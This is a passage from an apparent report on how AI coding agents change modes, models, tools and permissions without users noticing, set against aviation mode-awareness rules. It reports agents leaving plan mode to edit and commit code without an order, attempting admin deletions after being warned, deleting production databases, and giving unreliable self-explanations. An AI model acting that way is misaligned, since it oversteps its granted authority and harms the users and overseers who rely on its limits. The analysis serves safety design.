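Cursor's staff asked about a setting called Auto-Approved Mode Transitions, which lists the mode changes that Cursor may make without asking. They said Cursor should not have switched the user to agent mode automatically unless the list included the change from plan to agent. When it happened again, the user sent them the request ID and confirmed that the switch had been automatic. The staff could not reproduce the problem. They suggested adding a personal rule to reinforce the right behaviour, but the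 model would have had to interpret that instruction too. They later said that a recent update had addressed the problem, but did not explain what had changed.

Staff also wrote that month, in *`SwitchMode` is only accepting `plan` mode*, that the agent's own tool for changing modes could switch from agent to plan but not back. If that was true of Baumgarten's version, some other part of Cursor must have made the change, which makes the cause harder to identify.

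Two months earlier, in *Cursor started plan implementation and editing files without leaving Plan mode*, the model asked a user whether to include its findings in the plan. He answered "Do it", and the model started building. Both "do it" and "let's use it" would have been harmless in a plan mode that blocked edits. Both users knew which mode they had selected but were wrong about what it allowed, so their replies were mode errors.

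Cursor's staff explained in a January 2026 forum thread, *Plan mode*, that the agent could still use all of its tools in plan mode. Whether it moved from planning to building therefore depended on how the model interpreted the user's messages, "not strict logic". For questions, the staff recommended Cursor's *ask mode*, which gave the model only search tools.

When a limit exists only as an instruction to the model, any sentence can switch the mode. An MD-88 pilot could in principle check for ALT CAP (altitude capture mode) before touching the controls, but a Cursor user has no equivalent indicator, because the model resolves what "it" refers to only after the user has sent the message.

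The risk grows with the length of the discussion. If, for example, the model mistook one message in 200 for an order to build, the chance of at least one such mistake over 40 messages would be 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. The user who started the January thread said he tended to go back and forth refining complex plans, which is a sensible use of plan mode but gives the model many chances to misread him.

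### A button that changed while the reminders did not

In December 2025, a user reported in *PLAN mode UI button auto-switches to AGENT, chaos ensues* that the agent had edited a deployment script and committed the changes to the project's history. He had been planning changes to the script and had written, "just put the sed commands in the deploy-local script". (Sed is a program that edits text.) The table shows which mode each party thought was active, according to his report, which includes an account by the agent.

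| Party | Mode | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User | Plan | He had selected it and had not changed it |
| Interface | Plan, then agent | He said the button changed by itself |
| Reminders to the model | Plan | The agent's account of the text it received |
| Model | Unclear, but it acted as if it could edit | It edited the script and committed the result |

The model may have treated plan mode as active and still treated editing as allowed. The user quoted its reminders more fully in a later report. They included an instruction to go ahead if the user wanted the plan carried out, but also one to make no edits until "explicitly instructed". A request to put commands in a script could count as an explicit instruction.

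In that later report, *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)*, he says he watched the orange PLAN button turn into a grey AGENT button during another edit. If the mode changed before the edit, the reminders given to the model were out of date. If the edit came first, the button may have changed only to match what the agent was already doing. The agent suggested that Cursor switched the button when it detected edits, while the user suspected a hidden switch that turned plan mode off after some innocuous remark. A log could show the order of events, but he had refused to give Cursor a request ID because his code was private.

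The same report describes two earlier attempts, from the session in which the agent had edited the deployment script. After the user warned it about those edits, the agent tried to install software packages and to use administrator rights to delete lines from a deployed file. Immediately before both attempts, it had received a reminder not to make changes. The user cancelled the installation. The reminder did not stop the agent from attempting the deletion, but the computer blocked it by requiring a password.

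Ambiguous wording does not explain every case. *Another PLAN-mode disaster* describes a user who switched from agent mode back to plan mode after a test crashed. The agent then edited another file and ran a build, although the latest reminder it had received prohibited any change to the system and the button still showed PLAN. Cursor's staff thought the earlier edits in the conversation might have confused the model. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, they said that models were more likely to lose track of the restriction in long conversations.

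In *Plan mode allows editing files still*, staff recommended Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-5 over Gemini 3 Pro because plan mode worked more reliably with them, so someone who changes models may get a weaker or stronger plan mode under the same label. However, the user whose button changed reported using Sonnet 4.5.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. In *"Building..." plan, but agent conversation doesn't reflect that*, a user of a June 2026 version of Cursor clicked Build and files began to change, but the agent in the chat said it was still waiting for his approval. He suspected that Cursor had started another agent in the background.

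### A similar report about Copilot CLI

GitHub (2026) introduced plan mode in Copilot CLI, its coding agent for the terminal, in January. In this mode, the agent was supposed to analyse the request, ask questions and write a plan before writing any code. A user of version 0.0.411, which the release list *Every Build, Every Feature* dates to 17 February, asked the agent in plan mode to check whether a program's logs were reaching Loki, a log storage system, and to tell him what to check. He reported that the agent found a bug, left plan mode without telling him and edited production code. By his account he had asked only for an analysis, so this was a clearer overstep than the response to "let's use it".

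Two days after that release, GitHub added a tool for leaving plan mode that opens a dialog in which the user can review and accept the plan. The release notes do not connect the tool with the report. The agent still had to interpret some responses, because users could also give written feedback on the plan. In another report, the agent received "Implement the new feature" as feedback and started work, although its instructions were to suggest switching out of plan mode first.

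### What the reports can establish

These reports are good evidence that agents sometimes left plan mode without an order, especially since Cursor's staff acknowledged the problem and explained how it could happen. The reports cannot show how often it happened, because people post in a bug forum when something has gone wrong, and nobody there counts the planning sessions that went well. Ten reports could mean a rate of one in 1,000 or one in a million, depending on whether they came from 10,000 sessions or ten million.

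The number of reports also does not equal the number of people affected. The user who saw the button change filed three reports in two days. He later wrote that the problem had not recurred in a week of heavy use. This is encouraging but not strong evidence of a repair, because he had also said that the problem had stopped once before and then returned.

Several users supplied request IDs, which let Cursor's staff look up session logs, but other readers cannot inspect those logs. Much of the published detail comes from the agents. An agent's quotes of the text it received are useful, but its explanations of its own behaviour are much less reliable. In the case after the crashed test, the agent blamed its "debugging momentum", and the report includes no test of that explanation.

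### Refusing the edit

When the program enforces the limit on editing, the model may still misread "let's use it" as an order to build, but the program blocks the edit.

| Situation | Instructed limit | Enforced limit |
|---|---|---|
| The user agrees to a small change in the plan | The model may start building | The program refuses any edit to the code |
| The conversation becomes very long | The model may lose track of the limit | The limit stays the same |
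| The user wants a quick edit | The model can make it | The user has to switch modes first |
| The software wrongly records an approval | The model starts building | The program lifts the limit, and the model starts building |

The last row shows why a hard gate might not have prevented the 50-file incident. If Cursor treated the message as a click on Build, it would have lifted the limit too. The program would also need to check that a person had approved the plan.

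OpenAI tried to make the instruction to stay in plan mode less ambiguous. In a Codex prompt from a code change titled *plan prompt (#9975)*, it told the model that "user intent, tone, or imperative language" do not change the mode, and that it should respond to a request for execution by planning the execution. This removes the permission to go ahead that Cursor's reminders contained, but the limit still depends on the model following the instruction.

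Other products restrict the agent's tools. In plan mode, Google's terminal agent, Gemini CLI, cannot modify any files except its own plans (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). The restriction described in xAI's *Plan Mode* (2026) is narrower. The program rejects other edits until the user approves the plan, even in modes that normally approve actions automatically, but it doesn't stop shell commands from writing to files or apply the restriction to subagents. A user who sees "plan" in the status display could easily assume that the restriction covers shell commands and subagents too.

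### The case for letting the agent switch

A hard gate can also block what the user wants. In April 2026, ibutab complained in *Cursor cant jump automatically to build mode anymore* that Cursor should recognise when someone was asking for action. Staff thought he had probably once answered "Never" or "Don't ask again" when Cursor offered to switch, and that Cursor had silently rejected every switch since. At the time, users had no way to reset that choice. He had apparently forgotten a setting that was still in force, as Degani had with his cruise control.

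In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the programmer Armin Ronacher reports that Claude Code's plan mode relied mostly on instructions to the model. He asks why he should have to switch modes in the interface when he could just ask the model to plan with him, and he prefers to have the plan in an ordinary file that he can read and edit. This works well for someone who watches the agent closely, but people who left their desks while the agent was in plan mode were relying on it to wait.

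Restricting an agent's tools can make its planning worse. A Copilot CLI user, Arithmomaniac, found that entering plan mode in version 0.0.421-0 cut the agent's tools from about 47 to four. The agent could no longer collect results from background agents, but it kept PowerShell, a command shell that can normally change files, so the restriction did not reliably prevent edits.

A more selective gate partly avoids this drawback. Salesforce's *Agentforce Vibes 4.3.0* (2026) let its coding agent look up data in plan mode, which an earlier version had blocked. It still blocked writing, deployment, shell commands that do more than read, and new subagents, so it had neither of the gaps in xAI's version.

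The agent can also propose a switch and let the user accept or decline it. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a dialog for this. It keeps most of the convenience of switching in plain language, and one extra click takes much less work than undoing 50 unwanted files. Working on a separate branch of the code, as Cursor's staff recommended, makes files easier to restore, but it can't undo a change to a live system.

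Such a dialog still has to handle a user who doesn't answer. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, Cursor staff explained that approvals for mode switches expired after 15 seconds. If this happened while the user was working in another program, Cursor reported to the agent that the user had rejected the switch. One user had asked for plan mode and then turned to another task, so the agent received a message that he had rejected the mode he had requested. Cursor could have reported that nobody had answered.

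## Unannounced changes of model, tools and permissions in AI agent systems

A button in Cursor shows the user which mode he has selected, but often nothing shows which model answers a request, which tools that model can call, or what its credentials allow. All three fit the definition of a mode, because the same request has a different result when one of them changes. An agent can also have an outdated record of the files and systems it shares with other agents, much as a pilot can have an outdated belief about the autopilot, but those files and systems are not modes.

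### Which model answers

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a *router*, software that decides which version of the model answers each prompt. VentureBeat counted four versions, from nano to pro, plus an optional thinking mode for harder tasks. The router stopped working for part of launch day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Until then, users could judge this mainly by the quality of the answers, and a weak answer could come from a broken router, a smaller model or a hard question.

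OpenAI also put GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro in the main model selector, as The Decoder (2025) reported, and added a choice between Auto, Fast and Thinking, according to the newsletter AINews. Users who select Thinking make the change themselves, but under Auto the router still selects the model. OpenAI planned to switch users who reached their message limit to a mini version automatically until the limit reset.

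In late September, users noticed another kind of switch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety router, which might switch ChatGPT to a model designed to take extra care when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. The switch was temporary, the router decided separately for each message, and ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had originally described this routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", a much narrower trigger. Users could not turn the routing off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, and one of them called the model picker "basically UI theater".

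A user can ask the model whether a switch has happened, but he has to suspect one first. Because the router chooses a model for each message, his question may also go to a different model from the one that wrote the reply. A label on each reply would avoid both problems. There is a reasonable case for switching models without asking when a user is in distress, since he may not want to choose between them, but that doesn't justify hiding the switch afterwards.

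In February 2026, OpenAI's monitors were redirecting suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's first model rated "High" for cybersecurity capability, to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only an alpha version of the command-line program displayed a notice at first, and the other versions were due to follow within days. In *Ask HN* (2026), a subscriber describes how Codex became slower one afternoon and started to feel different. He turned on the program's logs and found that GPT-5.2 had produced the response. He noticed the change from the program's behaviour, which is also how pilots usually discover mode changes. His log is not enough to establish how many people were affected.

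With GPT-5.6, Codex instead displays a message that some of these requests need additional safety checks, and the user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promises that Codex will not silently switch models "through this control", but the promise does not cover other controls. Repeated flagged requests can also put a whole account under these checks temporarily, which slows even unrelated requests. This period has no fixed length, and new flagged activity extends it.

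### A limit that Anthropic meant to hide

In the ChatGPT and Codex cases, the notice was missing or late. Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that it intended to hide from users. The safeguard would make Claude less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, which describes its testing and safeguards, that this "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude would not fall back to another model, so a label naming the model would have been accurate but would not have revealed the change.

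Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company argued that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms, and that enforcing the rule through safeguards avoided helping the people most willing to break it. Critics replied that a tool should either do what users ask or notify them that it won't. The 0.03% figure also understates the effect, because the affected requests came from a small group of specialists, and any of them who got a poor answer had to wonder whether it was deliberate. Anthropic soon reversed the decision, telling Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff." In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the statement but wanted the company to drop this category of restriction altogether.

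| Arrangement | What changes | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's safety router, September 2025 | A different model answers single messages | Nothing, unless he asks |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 answers | At first, a notice only in the alpha version |
| GPT-5.6 in Codex, 2026 | An extra check delays the answer | A message, with an optional change of model |
| Fable 5's original limit, June 2026 | The same model helps less | Nothing |
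| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | An older model answers | A notice, and a label on the reply |

The last row is Anthropic's standard arrangement, which also covers Fable 5 and 5.1. Automated classifiers check each request, and if one flags it, Claude reruns it on a less capable model. The replacement depends on the topic. For a user who started with Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity and Opus 5 for risky biology. The user sees a notice, and the model picker stays on the replacement for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the fallback again, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation.

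This is much better than what the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver did when it lost its satellites, because the reply is labelled with the model that actually wrote it. But a user can still miss the switch while an agent works unattended. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a web page that the user has never seen can cause the switch. If he has left an agent running for the afternoon, the notice may appear hours before he returns, and a weaker model will have done the rest of the work. He can turn automatic switching off, and then the conversation pauses until he decides. On a long job, this avoids the drop in quality but delays the work.

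Programmers who build on Claude directly, unlike users of the app, get a refusal by default when a request is flagged. They can configure a fallback model, but Anthropic says the request still returns a refusal if that model is overloaded. Their software therefore has to handle the change explicitly, whereas a user of the app has to notice it.

### Tools that appear and disappear

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The application that runs the agent requests a list of tools from a server, with each tool's name, description and inputs. The server can change this list during a session. Under the June 2025 version of the specification, a server that has declared support for change notices *should* send one when its list changes. The notice contains no details, so the application has to request the list again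 to find out what changed, and its copy is out of date until it does.

The notice goes to the application, and the specification does not require the application to tell the user. Under the specification, applications should get the user's consent before running a tool, but how long an approval lasts is left open, so they can ask every time or remember the answer. Suppose a user permanently approves a tool called "send report" that posts to his team's internal channel, and an update makes the same tool email the report to customers as well. If the application stores approvals by name, the old approval covers the new behaviour. An application that also stored the tool's description, and asked again whenever it changed, would catch this, but it would show more prompts to people who already approve nearly all of them.

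A changing tool list can do harm, as when the Copilot CLI agent lost most of its tools on entering plan mode, but it can also be useful. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a privileged component creates new tools while other agents are working. The system started with only a command shell and ended with 25 tools, and the number of tasks completed rose from 45 to 63 out of 71, in 80% of the time and for 86% of the cost. Freezing the list at the start of a session would make the agent's options predictable but would prevent such gains.

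### Permissions that outlast or outgrow their purpose

A permission can become wrong without anyone changing it. *Always-on agents* keep memories, credentials and unfinished tasks from one session to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored credential that still works long after the user meant it to lapse. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on such systems and found that researchers had concentrated on how agents accumulate and retrieve information, while fewer had studied how to govern it, recover from errors in it or give it up. They want systems to record what authorises each stored item to influence an action and which user, task or period it applies to.

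*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes an incident in which Microsoft Copilot kept returning content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The owners had good reason to think that the code was no longer accessible, but Copilot was using copies stored before the change.

In other cases the permission was too broad for the task from the beginning. A Cursor agent doing routine work for the company PocketOS used an access token issued for managing internet domains. The token also permitted the deletion of live data, and the agent deleted the production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Checking the agent's permission mode would not have revealed this risk, because another company's system determined what the token could be used to do.

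In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was fixing a bug with the elevated permissions of an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Changes to live systems normally required approval from two people, but the inherited permissions gave Kiro the engineer's authority as well as access, which let it bypass this step. Kiro deleted the environment to recreate it, and an AWS service in mainland China was down for roughly 13 hours. Wang and colleagues, who rely on an entry in a public incident repository, add that Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

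Amazon disputes that this was a failure of AI. Replying to a Financial Times report in February 2026, it blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same interruption. The two accounts agree on the main point, that the role allowed more than it should have, but differ on how much it matters that an agent was using it. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but would have known beforehand that he was about to do it alone. When an agent chooses the steps, the person who assigned the bug may learn of the deletion only from its effects, so a second person's approval matters more when an agent is doing the work.

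Inheriting permissions is convenient, and other products use this approach. In Claude Code, for example, subagents inherit some of the main session's permission modes. It would be safer to give each task its own permissions and revoke them when the task ends. However, someone would then have to predict what each task needs, and if an agent stops halfway because it lacks access, people will be tempted to grant too much the next time.

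### Agents that act on stale views

When several agents work on the same system, one can change a value after another has read it. Each agent stores what it reads in its *context*, the running record on which it bases every later step. Lyu and colleagues explain that the context keeps the value as first read until something makes the agent read it again.

They measured an example on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run packaged software. A faulty update had left three services running a bad software image. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a *canary* of one of these services, geo. A canary is a copy that receives a small share of users' traffic so engineers can test it.

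| Time | Event | Agent A's view | Agent B's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the start | A lists the services | Three need repair | None yet |
| 4.5 seconds | B reads which image geo uses | Three need repair | geo uses this image |
| 6.1 seconds | B creates the canary from that image | Stale: the canary is missing | The canary matches geo |
| 8.2 seconds | A repairs the three services | The repair is complete | Stale: geo now uses another image |

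Both agents reported success, but the canary was left with the bad image, ready to receive real users at the next release. Neither agent made a mistake in its own task. If A had finished before B began, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had finished before A began, A would have found the canary and repaired it too. A listed the canary in its final check but judged it unrelated to the problem, much as a pilot may read a mode label without working out what it implies.

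Some systems try to prevent such conflicts by giving each agent its own files to change. That would not have helped here, because the fault came from what the two agents had read, and they never wrote to the same object. Giving each agent a separate copy of the whole system and merging the copies at the end works for source code, but not for a live cluster or a production database, which are hard to duplicate.

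Databases have dealt with this problem for decades, mainly in two ways. A program can lock whatever it uses until it has finished, or it can go ahead without locks, check at the end whether anything it read has changed, and start again if so. Database operations take milliseconds, so waiting and repeating cause little delay. Agents run for minutes or hours and read widely, so conflicts are more frequent and waste more time.

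Lyu and colleagues propose notifying an agent when another agent changes something the first has read. The notified agent then decides whether the change matters and, if so, redoes only the affected steps. If actions happened in the wrong order, the software reverses them using an undo step that each tool registers in advance. They compared the methods on ten tasks designed to produce conflicts.

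| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Model use (tokens) compared with one at a time | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | Fast | Not given | Only 13% of trials passed |
| Locks | 1.04 times | Not given | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Check at the end and retry | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent's notifications | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | Correctness within 5% of one at a time |

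Locking saved almost no time, and retrying was slower than running the agents one after another. Notification saved a useful amount of time, but unlike the database methods, it relies on the agent to judge correctly whether a change affects its plan. A cheap model misjudged this in 5% of trials. If each notification carried that risk independently, an agent that received ten would misjudge at least one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Many misjudgements would do no harm, and a stronger model might make fewer. Still, the guarantee depends partly on a model's interpretation, as it does for a limit set by instruction.

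The undo steps also have limits. In one case collected by Wang and colleagues, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the member's place when its user asked it to.

### Four agents writing to one record

Agents conflict more directly when they write to the same place. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) had four agents write at the same time to one shared entry in a system where the last write replaces the others. Agents silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials. This is expected under that rule, because if all four start from the same version and each saves its own, only one version can survive. In a larger experiment, 10 of 40 contributions survived. An agent whose work is lost receives the same confirmation as one whose work survives.

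S-Bus is a server that logs what each agent has read and in which version. When an agent tries to save, the server compares the log with the current versions and rejects the save if anything has changed. The agent must then reread and revise. In stress tests, S-Bus and two established databases rejected a total of 427,308 conflicting writes, and no corrupted write got through. Since the databases did equally well, Khan presents the advantage of S-Bus as convenience, because the server builds the log from ordinary web traffic and programmers do not have to add anything to their agents.

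However, the log is incomplete. An agent may rely on something it read several steps earlier, and within a single step the server could observe only 26.1% of the items agents referred to. Accumulating the log over a session raised coverage to 99.8% of the items agents reported using. But agents also reported using many items they had not used, and Khan estimates that the true coverage is below 70%.

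Preventing overwrites did not always improve the result either. When each agent wrote to its own entry and only read the shared ones, the final text was coherent in every trial, whether the agents' information was current or stale. When all the agents wrote to one entry, the results contradicted themselves more often with S-Bus (100% of trials) than without it (85.6%), because S-Bus preserved every contribution, including those that disagreed. An AI model judged the coherence, and Khan has not yet checked its judgements against a person's. He concludes that agents writing together need to take turns or have some way of merging their work.

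An agent may also need more than up-to-date information about its own task. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe a customer who receives credits from several service agents. Each credit is within the limit for the agent that issues it, but together they exceed the company's cap. Each agent would have to check the customer's total before issuing a credit, and two agents that checked at the same moment could still exceed the cap. A program that adds up the credits and refuses any that would exceed the cap would be more dependable.

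### The 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues have assembled the largest collection of cases relevant to how often such changes surprise people, although they were studying failures between people and agents in general. In June 2026 they took 3,754 records from two public repositories of AI incidents. They searched these by product name, by an "agentic" tag and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They read the linked reports and excluded 255 cases, for example those in which no real agent was involved or nothing had gone wrong. They sorted the remaining 695 into 12 types of failure, and one incident could belong to several. Two of the researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents, and their agreement on the types, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

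Two of the types are closely related to mode awareness. *Limited visibility*, in which users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do, accounts for 38 incidents. In one, a user asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until about 15 years of family photographs were gone. *Overextension of delegated authority*, which includes the Kiro and Copilot cases, accounts for 44 incidents.

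These are about 5% and 6% of the collection, but they are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many agent sessions took place over the same period. The repositories also depend on press reports, which favour severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English. Hidden changes are especially likely to be missing, since users can't report a change of model they never learn about. The search also missed relevant cases. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records they had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that about 230 more remain among the 2,775.

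The 38 incidents of limited visibility are not a count of mode confusion either, because the scheme has no such category. The PocketOS deletion, for instance, appears as an example of users having no time to intervene. Limited visibility appears in 19 of the 242 incidents in which the agent took the lead (about 8%) and in 19 of the 453 in which a person took part at each step (about 4%). The more independent agents are mostly recent, so the difference may reflect newer products or what journalists chose to cover. Neither repository records how many actions the agent took after the last human input or whether it had to ask for approval, and without those details the reports rarely show what the user believed at the time.

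## Design rules that keep the mode visible, and the evidence for them

Companies that make AI agents mostly decide for themselves how to show users which mode, model or permissions are in force, but aircraft manufacturers have had to follow a rule on displaying the autopilot's mode since at least 1978. That rule is the most developed guidance of its kind, and several of its ideas apply to other systems.

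### The rule for airliners

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates autopilots and autothrottles under 14 CFR 25.1329. The December 1978 version, reproduced in the FAA's *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329* (2022), required an indication of the current mode if the autopilot could be coupled to navigation equipment. It already ruled out using the position of a selector switch as that indication. A switch shows which mode someone selected, and it stays in that position if the software later changes the mode or the selected mode never engages.

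Rosenkrans reports that the FAA proposed a broader rule in 2004, after concluding from studies that pilots' poor awareness of modes and mode changes was "a significant safety vulnerability". The rule took effect in 2006. The current text, in eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, requires manufacturers to indicate the current mode, "including any armed modes, transitions, and reversions". A reversion is an automatic return to another mode, often a more basic one. Each pilot must be able to see the indications in all expected lighting. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has harmonised its equivalent, CS 25.1329, with the US rule.

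The 2006 rule requires an alert when the autopilot or autothrottle disengages. For the autopilot, both pilots must get a visual warning and a sound unlike any other in the cockpit, because one of them has to take the controls immediately. For the autothrottle, they must get a caution, which is less urgent and need not include a sound. Neither alert would have helped at Amsterdam or San Francisco, where the autothrottle stayed engaged in a mode that did not hold the speed. The rule also requires protection against unsafe speeds, but according to the US Department of Transportation it applies to new designs and significant changes to old ones, and both aircraft types that crashed had entered service in the 1990s.

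FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), an advisory circular, describes one acceptable way to comply. Its advice depends on what the change means for the pilots.

| Event | What the FAA advises |
|---|---|
| An armed mode becomes active | Draw attention to the label briefly, for example with a box and flashing for ten seconds |
| Altitude capture begins | Show it, because the pilot's inputs may now have different effects |
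| The autopilot goes from capturing the runway's radio beam to tracking it | No indication needed |
| A mode fails to engage or arm when the pilot selects it | Make the failure apparent |
| The autothrottle engages by itself to protect the speed | Show that it has engaged, and why |
| Low-speed protection stays active | Give a visual alert and a sound |
| The autopilot leaves approach mode but stays engaged | Give a visual alert, a sound or both |

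The FAA acknowledges in the circular that a label may not be clear or compelling enough to communicate a mode change, especially when pilots are busy. It therefore advises manufacturers to consider what would happen if the crew missed the change and add an alert if necessary.

### Heuristics for people and machines working together

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers 14 rules of thumb for systems outside the cockpit. The researchers reviewed 120 articles on display design, human factors and related subjects, and drew up requirements for machines that work with people. Eight practitioners used these requirements to evaluate five designs, and the researchers then revised them. Thirteen other practitioners each scored two technologies against the revised requirements, from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied),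 and explained their scores. The researchers used these comments to produce the final version.

Under the heuristic on modes, a system should always show its current mode. It should also display what it does in that mode, what its goals are, and what conditions will change the mode, and it should clearly notify the user when the mode changes. These recommendations cover the same elements as the definition of mode awareness, including the ability to anticipate the next change.

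The practitioners' comments can show whether the heuristics are clear and usable, but not whether products that follow them cause fewer mode errors. Jalaeian and colleagues say the heuristics still need empirical evaluation in practice.

### Fewer modes and one record of them

The simplest way to reduce mode confusion is to have fewer modes. If any of *n* modes could follow any other, there would be *n*(*n* − 1) possible changes, which is 600 for 25 modes and 42 for seven. Real autopilots allow far fewer changes, partly because some of their modes belong to separate functions, but the number still grows quickly as modes are added. Boeing's proposed design got down to seven modes by using the same ones for approach, landing, go-around and taxiing as for the rest of the flight.

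The evidence for this feature is indirect. Pilots on the 737 trainer handled routine tasks well but had trouble with rules they seldom needed, which suggests that fewer special cases would help. No published study seems to have compared crews flying with seven modes and crews flying with 25.

Removing a mode may also remove a useful function. Designers may also remove the label but keep the mode, leaving it hidden. The NASA and Rockwell Collins team that analysed a regional jet's autopilot specification found several such hidden modes, according to Rosenkrans. Claude Code's "plan mode on" label has the same defect because it covers both an enforced limit and an instructed one. Two modes can safely share a label only if the difference between them doesn't matter to anyone who relies on the label.

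When every display and component reads the mode from one authoritative record, no copy can go out of date. The FAA advises that two autopilots should never be engaged in different modes, and gives the same advice for flight directors, which show each pilot how to steer.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where scientists use AI coding agents to build and run large computations on shared machines. The team once maintained two copies of the agents' instructions by hand, and the copies diverged until one had instructions for Docker and the other for Apptainer, a different program for packaging software. To prevent this from happening again, Studio now has one copy, and the automated build fails if a second appears. When a user changes a setting that affects the agent, Studio restarts the software that runs the agent so that the new value applies immediately.

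A restart may interrupt work, and any error in a single record reaches every component that reads it. The *Royal Majesty*'s chart, radar map and off-track alarm all used the same wrong position from one receiver, so they agreed with each other. The mode should have one record, but the facts used to judge whether the mode is appropriate should therefore come from more than one source.

### Position, signals and causes

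The FAA recommends displaying modes in the pilot's forward field of view, with active and armed modes in different places and colours. The eye-tracking results support placing them near the speed and altitude, which pilots watch most. On the *Royal Majesty*, the receiver was behind the bridge console, and the crew missed its change of mode. But position alone isn't enough, because pilots still miss many changes on an annunciator that is already on the main display. The drivers reported lower awareness with two overlays, which suggests that each addition also takes space and attention from something else.

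A signal at each uncommanded mode change can alert operators even if they aren't looking at the mode display when it happens. The best evidence is the simulator experiment in which busy pilots detected nearly every change signaled by wrist vibration.

A prompt signal can also make the cause easier to work out. Rosenkrans quotes a DC-9 captain whose first officer was cleaning the autopilot's control panel with a wet wipe in February 2007 and accidentally knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb. Light turbulence hid the climb from both pilots until an altitude alert sounded 250 feet above their assigned level. A signal at the moment of the change would have come while the first officer's hand was still on the panel.

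Displaying the mode can interrupt the user's work. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by how much they intrude on that work, from showing nothing, through highlighting and recommending, to stopping the work or taking control. They advise using the least intrusive option that is sufficient, because a forceful, misleading interruption can make people perform worse than they would have without it.

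The display can also show why the mode changed and which change to expect next. Labels for armed modes already show the next change, but labels that show the cause are rarer. At Amsterdam, such a label would have read something like "idle thrust: height below 27 feet" while the aircraft was near 2,000 feet, giving a pilot who read it good reason to doubt the autothrottle.

The FAA also wants displays to reveal conflicts between a pilot's own commands. Its example is a pilot who orders a climb and then selects an altitude below the aircraft. The display should show which command the autopilot will follow.

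There is little direct evidence for this feature. In the driving simulator, a line showing the car's planned path had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Causes and predictions also take longer to read than a mode's name, and they may be wrong, particularly if an AI model writes them. The explanations Cursor's agents gave for leaving plan mode were mostly guesses.

### Consent before control moves

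A system can require the person in charge to agree before control passes to someone or something else. Normal transfers of control on the *John S. McCain* required this agreement, but the collision followed a transfer in the mode that removed the requirement.

The pilot must also be able to take back control directly. The FAA advises that the autopilot should disengage when a pilot pushes hard against it, but not when someone bumps the control column while getting into a seat. On some aircraft, 25 pounds of force is enough to disengage it when the aircraft is not on approach. A lower threshold would cause more accidental disengagements, while a higher one would leave pilots pushing against the autopilot for longer.

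Studio applies consent to AI agents through three levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the agent may do | What needs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Answer questions and propose changes | Applying every change |
| Approve (the default) | Run commands and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders | Changes elsewhere, and every submission of a workflow to the shared machines |
| Autopilot | Act without confirmation | Nothing |

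At the default level, an agent must always ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because the files there include the agent's own configuration. Without this rule, an agent could change its own permissions through what looked like an ordinary file edit. That would be an uncommanded mode change made by the component the mode is supposed to restrict. Submitting a workflow also needs confirmation, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands.

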